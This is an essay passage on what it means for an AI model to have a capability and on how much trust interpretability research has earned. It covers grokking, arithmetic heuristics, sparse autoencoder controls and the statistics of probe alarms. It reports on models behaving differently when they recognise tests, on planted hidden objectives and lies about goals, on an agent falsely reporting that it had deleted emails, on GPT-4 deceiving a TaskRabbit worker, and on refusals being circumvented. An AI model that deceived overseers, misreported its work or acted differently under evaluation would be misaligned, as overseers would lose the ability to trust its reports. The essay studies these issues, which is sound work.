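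Cappelen and Dever could answer that the spreadsheet does nothing else. It can't read a Werewolf transcript, explain its decision or notice that a patient's details are inconsistent, so we don't find the other mental states that normally come with belief. This is a good answer, and it gets stronger as the range of tasks grows, because a simple mechanism can't handle them all. But it doesn't tell us what kind of mechanism can. The models might hold an estimate of the patient's risk and use it for each question, or work out a similar estimate from scratch every time. Smolin and Wilder had the models write out their reasoning before every answer, so either process could have produced the pattern they found.

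## Does what a model can do depend on how it does it?

A hospital that only wants good estimates of its patients' risk may not care how a model arrives at them, unless the model's method fails on patients unlike the ones in the tests.

### Kevin and the Ming vases

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what we mean when we say that a model can do something. They begin with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so we would try him on many vases. A few mistakes in a badly lit room wouldn't show that he lacks the skill, because he might do well in good light. This suggests a simple definition, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers have this definition in mind.

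They think this definition is too generous. Kevin may have seen all the vases before and memorised the labels. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, his perfect score wouldn't show whether he can detect forgeries. Similarly, if a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

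BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that three crude rules could largely explain its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Under that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". BERT did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

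On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

### What counts as trying?

Harding and Sharadin count a model's output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. This doesn't assume that the model has a will. They offer a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't.

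A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer when we replace 23 with 24, and the same answer when we reword the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to say 57 fails the first test, because it says 57 for any numbers. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer may change when only the wording does. A model that always gave a total one too low would still seem to be trying to add, but getting it wrong.

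Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in every situation. Real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together might be two such abilities. In translation, almost any change to the text matters, so testers may have no irrelevant changes to try. Several explanations may also fit the same answers equally well. In such cases, researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings and alter them.

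This gives internal evidence a role, but it doesn't yet mean that interpretability research settles what a model "can" do the way chemistry settles what counts as "gold". Tracing the model's computation may just be the best way to find out what its output is directed at. However, many philosophers think that an action is directed at a goal only because of some state inside the agent. If they are right and the same is true of models, the internal state is part of what makes the claim about capability true. Harding and Sharadin leave this open.

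Their treatment of shortcuts suggests that the mechanism matters less than it first seems. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right verdict on every vase, they would say that he can detect forgeries. Sorting by wear doesn't qualify, because a forgery can be in excellent condition. Even if Kevin had only memorised certain vases, he could work for an auctioneer who never sells any others. Whether he "can do it" depends on which vases we have in mind. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to make this explicit by claiming a capability only over a stated set of inputs.

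### Why failure shows less than success

If a model keeps succeeding across the stated range and we have ruled out coincidence, it has the capability, whatever its mechanism. Failure is harder to interpret because the conditions may have caused it. Language models often do better when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which models solved more abstract puzzles after researchers changed how the text was divided into tokens.

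A model may also fail at a task because it doesn't attempt it. Chatbots refuse many harmful requests because developers train them on people's preferences between answers, but an unusual prompt or a little retraining often gets round the refusals. Harding and Sharadin conclude that this training mostly changes how often a model attempts such tasks, and has little effect on how well it does them when it tries.

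Their definition has a problem if the training works perfectly. Suppose no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. We would probably say that the model can't produce any, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some real chance of producing an output that counts as an attempt.

A model can also fail at a whole task even though it can do one part of it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures how well models that handle both images and text perform a step without help, after being given correct answers to the earlier steps, and after being given wrong ones. Suppose a model misreads the heights of two bars on a chart and so gets the difference wrong. If it subtracts correctly once someone supplies the right heights, its earlier failure was not evidence that it can't subtract,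 though it still can't answer questions about charts by itself.

Help can produce a misleading success as well as explain a failure. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system's capability by what it can reach within fixed limits on work and input, and counts any change in the task input that reduces the work needed as "assistance". In a well-known test of GPT-4, evaluators from the organisation now called METR reported that the model had deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) reports that the researcher Melanie Mitchell objected that the evaluators had prompted the model heavily and guided it along the way. If so, the episode shows more about what GPT-4 could do with that guidance than about what it could do alone.

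The marking can also be at fault. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. BERT did well on a test that wasn't sound. After an update, GPT-4 appeared to get worse at programming on a test that wasn't complete. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that the model had only begun to format its code differently, and the automatic marking rejected the new format.

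Showing that a model can't do something would require ruling out success in every suitable set of conditions, and nobody can try them all. Testers can search hard for good prompts. They can also retrain the model slightly, since a skill that appears after very little retraining was probably there already. For some dangerous abilities, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

### Adding numbers on a circle

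A small network that does one kind of arithmetic shows what we can gain from knowing a model's mechanism. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how the network does addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 makes 37, as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The researchers trained a one-layer network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They then worked out its method from its weights and activations.

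The network treats each number as a position on a circle. It represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle of one step. Each *w* equals 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so 113 steps lead exactly back to the start after *k* turns. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The network has only the separate positions of *a* and *b*, but it can combine them by multiplication:

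cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

On an ordinary clock, one hour is 30 degrees. For 2 + 1 the formula gives 0.5 × 0.866 − 0.866 × 0.5 = 0, which is the cosine of 90 degrees, the position of three o'clock. A matching formula gives the sine.

The network then computes a score for every possible answer *c*, based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when *c* is the right answer.

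With a single value of *k*, two wrong answers always score 0.998, so the right answer would win by very little. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five values and added up the results. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50, with each value weighted equally for simplicity.

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
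| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 45 nearly ties with 37 when *k* is 14, but the other values pull it down.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Terms of this form explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. The network did worse when the researchers removed any of the five components from the output, and it did better than before when they kept only those five.

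*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks learn modular addition by one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza". Two networks could then give the same answers to all 12,769 questions by different methods, and it would be odd to say that only one of them can add modulo 113.

### The method came before the right answers

The network memorised the training pairs before it learned this method. For thousands of rounds of training, it got those pairs right and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 rounds, its accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

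Nanda and colleagues took two measurements of the network at earlier stages of training. In the first, they kept only the five components in the network's output and measured the size of its errors. In the second, they removed those components and measured how much this hurt its answers to the training pairs.

| Rounds of training | What the measurements suggest | Performance on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
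| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It comes to rely on the circular method for the training pairs | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds what it had memorised | Rises sharply |

So the circuit was largely in place well before the scores on new pairs improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which swamped the general method. The training also penalised large weights, and this penalty gradually removed the memorised answers because they needed more weight than the general method did.

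Whether the network could add after 9,000 rounds depends on the definition of capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* discusses a definition on which a model can add if it contains any circuit able to add, active or not. On that definition, the network could already add while it was still getting most new sums wrong. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success in some conditions. The network did better when the researchers filtered its output, but they made the filter from the inner workings of the finished network, and we would have to stretch the idea of "conditions" a long way to include it. It seems more natural to say that the network had most of what it needed to add but couldn't yet use it. An examiner who found the circuit would still have had a better idea of how the network would later perform than one who saw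 only the scores.

That examiner would have needed luck, though. Nanda and colleagues chose the five components by studying the network after training had ended, so nobody could have made the same measurements during training. They also say they can't predict when such a jump will happen. The analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network was tiny and had only one task.

### Subtraction by many small rules

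Large language models don't seem to do arithmetic so neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, follow a general procedure, like a child adding in columns, or have memorised the answers.

One of their examples is 226 − 68. To find the parts of the model that matter, they replaced the activations of one part with its activations for a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the model became less likely to answer 158. By their measure, the parts they identified accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 units were enough, roughly 1.5 percent of the layer's total.

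Most of these units follow a simple rule. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a pattern in only one of the two numbers and pass on information for later layers to use. The model answers 158 because several rules each raise that number's score slightly, though no single unit picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It resembles the mixture of estimate and memorised table that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59.

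The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important units to a rule, but that figure depends partly on their list of rules and on how close a match they required. The 96 percent figure comes only from problems the models answered correctly, so it doesn't describe how they fail.

Llama 3 passes Harding and Sharadin's test for subtraction with numbers up to 1,000 if it is reliable over that range and its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording. The objection that this isn't "real" subtraction is about the model's method, and it may be true without affecting what the model can do.

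A model's method affects how well it handles numbers it wasn't tested on. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, so success on small problems gives little reason to expect success on large ones, unless the model has other rules for them or writes out its working. The circular method explains why a network trained on 30 percent of the pairs could answer nearly all the rest. But that network has inputs for only 113 numbers, so no prompt could make it add modulo 114. We can establish this limit from how the network is built, which we couldn't do from any number of failed tests.

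### Can a known mechanism predict mistakes?

If we can tell from the mechanism how far a model's success will extend, researchers who know the mechanism should be better at predicting where the model will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* on five tasks, ranging from sentences like the one about John giving Mary the milk to general multiple-choice questions.

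In one task, a model reads the price of an item and says whether it lies between two other prices. Researchers already had an account of the steps involved, such as checking whether the price is above the lower limit. Huang and colleagues then made the questions less familiar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Changes of this kind made models less accurate, even though the right answers stayed the same.

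Their most successful method checks whether the model is still using the known steps. They take the part of the activations that represents an intermediate result for a new question and copy it into the model while it processes old questions it had answered correctly. If the model then tends to give its answer to the new question, the intermediate result is controlling the answer in the usual way, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is correct. If the copied activations have little effect, the model probably reached that answer in some other way, and the method treats it as doubtful.

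Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. On familiar questions, the methods based on known mechanisms did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar questions they did clearly better than the alternatives, and the best mechanism-based method improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. These included probes, which also use internal evidence but choose activations without knowing whether they affect the answer. So the advantage came from knowing what causes the model's answers, not just from having access to its activations.

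This is encouraging evidence that knowing a model's mechanism can help us judge its answers in new cases, but the method has limits. Researchers have to find the mechanism first, and for the more open-ended tasks they had found only part of it. They also need a set of questions with known answers, and they have to run the model on each new question before they can judge its answer. A hospital could use the method to flag a particular answer as suspect, but not to predict which kinds of patient the model will get wrong.

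### How much should a good answer count?

Some scientists think that good performance is no evidence of general abilities such as understanding unless we have a theory of what produces it. They point out that people readily see minds in machines. The psychologist Gary Marcus gives the example of a program that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Observers said the program had realised that it should dig a tunnel through the wall. But such programs often fail after small changes to the game, and Marcus concludes that this one had no concept of a wall or a tunnel.

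Rushing agrees that people attribute too much to machines but thinks the proposed rule is a bad remedy. On his reading, the rule says that passing a test shouldn't change how likely we think it is that a system understands, unless we also know whether it has some crucial feature, such as a connection between its words and things in the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the chances that a system understands:

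| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 80% | 60% |
| Lacks the feature | 20% | 10% |

Passing is evidence of understanding in both rows. But according to the rule, systems that pass and systems that fail must be equally likely to understand overall. If that likelihood is 40 percent, a third of the systems that pass must have the feature (⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 20 = 40), compared with three fifths of those that fail (⅗ × 60 + ⅖ × 10 = 40). Failing the test would then be evidence that a system has the feature. As Rushing says, we would have to think a rubbish bin more likely to have the feature after it failed to answer our questions.

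Rushing argues that a weaker rule, on which behaviour counts for very little, usually has the same problem. He is less convincing here. A sceptic may think that understanding requires the crucial feature and that very few machines have it. She can then consistently say that a good answer makes understanding several times more likely but still very unlikely. However, she would need evidence that the feature is so rare.

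Rushing advises us to ask what could have caused the behaviour and how plausible each cause is, and to revise our theories when a system does something they ruled out. For capabilities, this means claiming little beyond what the test showed. If a model sets up a copy of another model on a server when asked, it can do that. The test doesn't show whether it would copy itself without being asked, which is often what safety evaluators want to know.

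### Models that recognise a test

Rushing also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that a dangerous model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, such a model isn't trying, so its failures are no evidence that it lacks the capability. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, and its behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring separately how often a model attempts something and how well it does when it tries, and recognising a test could distort both figures.

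A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 realistic tests and never leaks confidential information. If the tests were a random sample of its ordinary work, we could say with 95 percent confidence, using a standard rule of thumb, that it leaks in at most 3 cases in 1,000, or 0.3 percent. But suppose it recognised 800 of the tests. Only the other 200 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the limit rises fivefold to 3 in 200, or 1.5 percent.

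To do this calculation, testers need to know which tests the model recognised. Its written reasoning sometimes shows this, but the model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can therefore look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes obvious tests from ordinary requests, suppress it, and rerun the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that suppressing such patterns made some kinds of bad behaviour more common. The results are in the model's 2025 system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.

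A result like this means that the original tests gave too favourable a picture, at least in part. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the model no longer recognising the test. Any interference with the activations may make a model behave worse, so researchers should also suppress patterns chosen at random and compare the effects. The pattern may also have other uses, such as helping the model notice that an email looks fake. Suppressing it could then make the model less careful about real fraud, even if the model had never behaved better because it recognised a test.

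If suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested doesn't change its behaviour, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise tests in some other way that the researchers missed. Developers also can't treat the rate of bad behaviour under suppression as a forecast, because customers will use the model without suppression, and it will mistake some of their requests for tests. Developers could make a better forecast by comparing the model's behaviour in tests it recognises, in tests it doesn't, and in a sample of real use, with the internal signal helping to sort the cases.

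## How much trust have interpretability findings earned?

A developer that uses an internal signal to sort its tests is trusting the researchers who found the signal. Its customers and regulators have to trust those researchers too, and most couldn't check the work themselves. They are in much the same position as a patient whose two doctors disagree. Philosophers have asked how someone in that position can choose sensibly.

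### Five ways to judge an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that when a layperson relies on an expert, her trust is blind, because she doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies in *Experts* (2001) that she can still have good reasons of her own to think the expert knows. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

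Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but they raise a puzzle. A layperson who can't judge an expert's answers today presumably couldn't judge last year's answers either. His solution is that some answers become easier to check with time. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. People can similarly check a mechanic's work by seeing whether the car starts. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have knowledge that laypeople lack.

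Interpretability findings rarely become this easy to check. A layperson can't directly observe a feature for numbers ending in 6, for example. An outsider can check the field mainly when it predicts what a model will do, or when researchers look for something that somebody else has hidden in a model. Those results should count for more with her than a striking diagram of a circuit. Even then she may need help, since some philosophers doubt that people can apply tests like Goldman's well without some expertise in the field. For example, to interpret a probe's score of 98 percent, she has to know what the probe was tested on.

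### Should an expert's opinion replace one's own?

Suppose the experts pass these tests. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski have argued that an authority's verdict should then replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange (2025) sets out the main argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If someone is reliably better than you at answering a certain kind of question, you will be right most often if you adopt her answers. Whenever you let your own opinion change the answer, you risk lowering your accuracy.

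On the rival view, a layperson should treat the expert's verdict as strong evidence and weigh it along with everything else she knows. Its defenders point out that experts may overlook something she has noticed. People who have learned to trust a bad authority would also find it hard to stop if they had to set their own doubts aside. And if the expert gives only a verdict, a layperson who discards her own reasons gets no others to replace them.

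The two views often lead to the same choice. Suppose an interpretability researcher is right 90 percent of the time about whether a model will fail at a certain kind of task, and a regular user is right 60 percent of the time. If they disagree, a user who adopts the researcher's opinion will be 90 percent confident in it. If she weighs both opinions instead, starting from even odds and assuming that they judged independently, the odds are 6 to 1 in the researcher's favour, or about 86 percent. Either way, she should bet on the researcher. Which view she takes matters more when the researcher is only slightly more accurate than she is, or when she has unusually strong evidence, such as months of watching the model make the same mistake.

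Lange prefers the second view. He writes about deference to AI systems, but his conditions for holding back apply equally well to human experts. He thinks people should hesitate to defer if the question lies outside the area where the authority has proved reliable, if the authority shows signs of bias or repeated error, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the authority probably didn't consider. To apply these conditions to interpretability researchers, we need to know where their methods have worked and where they have failed.

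### One small network, 45,543 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's standards of evidence lead to a single explanation of how a model does something, as readers naturally assume. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either. Both methods always give the same results, but they use different steps.

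The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", that fitted its activations. The average circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

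They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a procedure and looking for units that carried out its steps. To test a match, they changed the activations of those units and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They tried only two procedures, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different matches to the network between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Networks that learned several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

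The 85 circuits are the easiest part of this to dismiss, because a part that could do the job alone may not be doing it in the intact network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should match the network's activations layer by layer, and not only its outputs, because the explanation researchers are trying to extract is the network's own sequence of steps. This standard might rule out many of the circuits. But the 159 matches passed a test that changed activations inside the full network, which is the kind of evidence researchers usually trust most.

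Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have a single correct way to be divided up. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and none of these is the only true description. This is a good answer when two explanations describe a network at different levels of detail, but it is less helpful here because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level that disagree about which steps the network takes.

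The disagreement may be harmless for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, someone who only wants to know what the network will answer could rely on any explanation that predicts its answers correctly. But predicting the answers correctly doesn't show which steps the network took to reach them.

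It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models, which are much larger and perform many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku completely, so researchers who have found one explanation of its behaviour can't say how many others would also fit.

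### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo because patients often improve anyway. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features. The researchers took several open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random numbers as weights. These copies had learned nothing and couldn't produce a sensible sentence. The researchers looked for features in both the trained and the random versions.

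Because a sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write a description of each one from examples of text in which it is active. The feature's score measures how accurately a language model can use that description to pick out other places where the feature is active. In the larger models, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The trained versions did clearly better only in the smaller models.

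A random network still receives real text, and it scrambles a given word the same way every time. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is therefore easy to find and describe, even if the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. This didn't happen in the random networks. So training changes the features in a way that the usual score doesn't detect.

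A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the tool on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, three leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and a fourth recovered 43 percent. Yet all four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which researchers might have taken as a sign that the designs were working. The designs mainly found the most common features, which is worrying for safety work because the features that matter most there may be rare.

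The same researchers also worked with a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, throughout training.

| Test | Ordinary version | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Finding descriptions that predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
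| Matching individual features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's answers in a targeted way | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that a feature means what its label suggests. They don't show that ordinary features are meaningless, because the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. There is better evidence for the label on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because researchers checked how the feature responded to other bridges and what happened when they made it more active. They can hardly do that for all 30 million features in the substitute that Anthropic built for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

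In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. The team used features from sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, and found that simple linear probes worked better. It decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues cite this among several disappointing attempts to use the features. An outsider can understand the result without any theory of features, since one detector made fewer mistakes than another. But probes also read a model's activations, so the result is evidence only against sparse autoencoders, not against studying a model's internals in general.

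Circuit tracing has a different weakness, which is that readers who know only the examples described at length would overestimate it. The Anthropic researchers who used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but those detailed examples are successes. They also decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, so another team might have reported a different fraction.

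### Finding a goal that someone planted

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams of its own researchers to find the hidden objective of the Claude variant it had trained to pander to the known biases of reward models. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed.

This test is as close as the field comes to conclusively confirming a prediction, because the people who set it knew the answer. It is unclear how much of the success came from examining the model's internals, since the three successful teams could also search the training data, which may have helped them as much as the weights did. To separate the two, Anthropic would have needed a team with the data but no access to the internals. The test also involved only one model with one objective.

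*AuditBench* (2026) describes a much larger set of tests, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. AI agents investigated the models using various tools, some of which examined the models' internals. Sometimes a tool found the relevant evidence but the agent still failed to reach the right conclusion. This matters for deference because people outside the field usually hear only the conclusion. Tools that worked when researchers had planted a behaviour with one training method also often failed when they had used another, and nobody knows which method produces models most like a future model with a real hidden goal.

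*AuditBench* also gives a reason to suspect that all such tests are too easy. The extra training used to plant a behaviour may change only a small, easily interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely and be harder to find.

The strongest recent result comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which compared two models trained to have different goals. Both denied having a particular goal that only one of them had. The researchers left out the models' private reasoning, which made the two sets of conversations so alike that a reader could not have told which model was lying. The best probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that another team had found probes ineffective in the same setting earlier that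 year.

They attribute the improvement to a more powerful probe and far more varied training data. They trained the probe on about 153,000 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the last statement is false. In many of these, a model answers a question wrongly and then claims to have answered accurately. The probe largely generalized from these falsehoods to lies that could be recognized only from how the model was trained.

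The researchers had to assume that a model believed it had the goal before they could say it lied. They count a model as believing a claim if it had to learn that claim to do well in training. A critic who thinks belief requires more could reject the word "lie" and still accept that the probe can distinguish the two models.

Internal evidence had a much smaller advantage where behaviour was already revealing. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested AI agents that were secretly working on a second task. Given one step from the secret task and one harmless step, the best probe ranked the secret one as more suspicious 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probe was far cheaper to run, which could be a good reason to use it, but an outsider who distrusted probes could have used the action monitor with little loss of accuracy.

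Variety in the training data seems to matter for other probes too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes scored above 0.96 on clean tests but became fragile when the test material differed from the training data. Probes trained on a wider range of styles scored about 0.98 even on styles they hadn't encountered. This suggests that the earlier failures came mostly from narrow training rather than a basic limit on what a probe can detect. However, developers can't collect training examples of a form of deception that nobody has thought of.

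### How often is an alarm right?

A probe can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe for deception caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests when set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 of a model's responses is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 responses, it wouldflag 95 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so more than 90 percent of its alarms would be false.

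Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, but the probe flags 1 percent of those as well, which makes 999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is right is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

More than nine in ten alarms are false because honest responses far outnumber deceptive ones. If 1 response in 10 were deceptive, 91 percent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A probe that performs well on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers can therefore perform very differently in ordinary use.

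The false-alarm rate matters, and developers may not be able to lower it without missing most of the deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as a limited number of searches. One model ran out of searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the emails it was supposed to. The researchers trained a probe to detect such false reports. Given one false report and one honest one, it ranked them correctly about 98 percent of the time. But when they set it to flag 2 percent of honest cases, it caught only 57 percent of the false reports, and at 1 percent only 19 percent.

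These figures are compatible because most honest reports are easy to recognise as honest, which is enough for a good ranking, but the alarm threshold depends on the few that look most suspicious. If those score as high as many false reports, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them will also miss those false reports.

The table applies several error rates to 100,000 responses, 100 of which are deceptive.

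| Probe | Deception caught | Honest responses flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Example | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Example | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 94% | 3% | 94 | 2,997 | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57% | 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 19% | 1% | 19 | 999 | 2% |

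The last two rows may understate how well probes work in general. Zhang and colleagues studied several closed models whose activations they couldn't read, so they ran the finished transcripts through a smaller open model and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe was therefore detecting how another model represents a false report, and a probe on the original model might do better.

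A probe can still be useful even if only 9 percent of its alarms are correct. The company's reviewers would read 1,094 responses instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged responses would be deceptive. But the company would be wrong to announce that the model had lied whenever the probe raised an alarm.

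A second probe with the same error rates could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first probe's. An alarm from both would then be right about 90 percent of the time. But two probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the second alarm may add almost no evidence.

### Do interpretability researchers agree?

Goldman makes the same point about people. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 90 percent of the time if it is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that it is true by 9. A second, equally good expert who reaches his view independently multiplies them by 9 again, for a combined factor of 81. But if he repeats whatever she says, like the guru's slavish followers in Goldman's extreme case, he would have agreed with her whether or not the claim was true, so the factor stays at 9.

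Many interpretability researchers use the same few tools, so they may share the same errors. If two teams both use sparse autoencoders and find similar features in a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used unrelated methods. The controls with random networks suggest that both teams could get convincing labels for features even where there was little to find.

Researchers do agree about how much remains unsolved. Nearly thirty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and other organisations, including several universities, wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Some of them work for competing companies, and all of them would probably benefit if outsiders thought the field had already succeeded, which makes their agreement that basic problems remain open more believable.

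They disagree more about what the field will be able to deliver. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The following month Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the field was unlikely to provide that kind of assurance, though its methods were still worth having as one safeguard among several. Amodei was setting a target and Nanda was making a forecast, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but a regulator who planned to rely on interpretability would draw different lessons from them.

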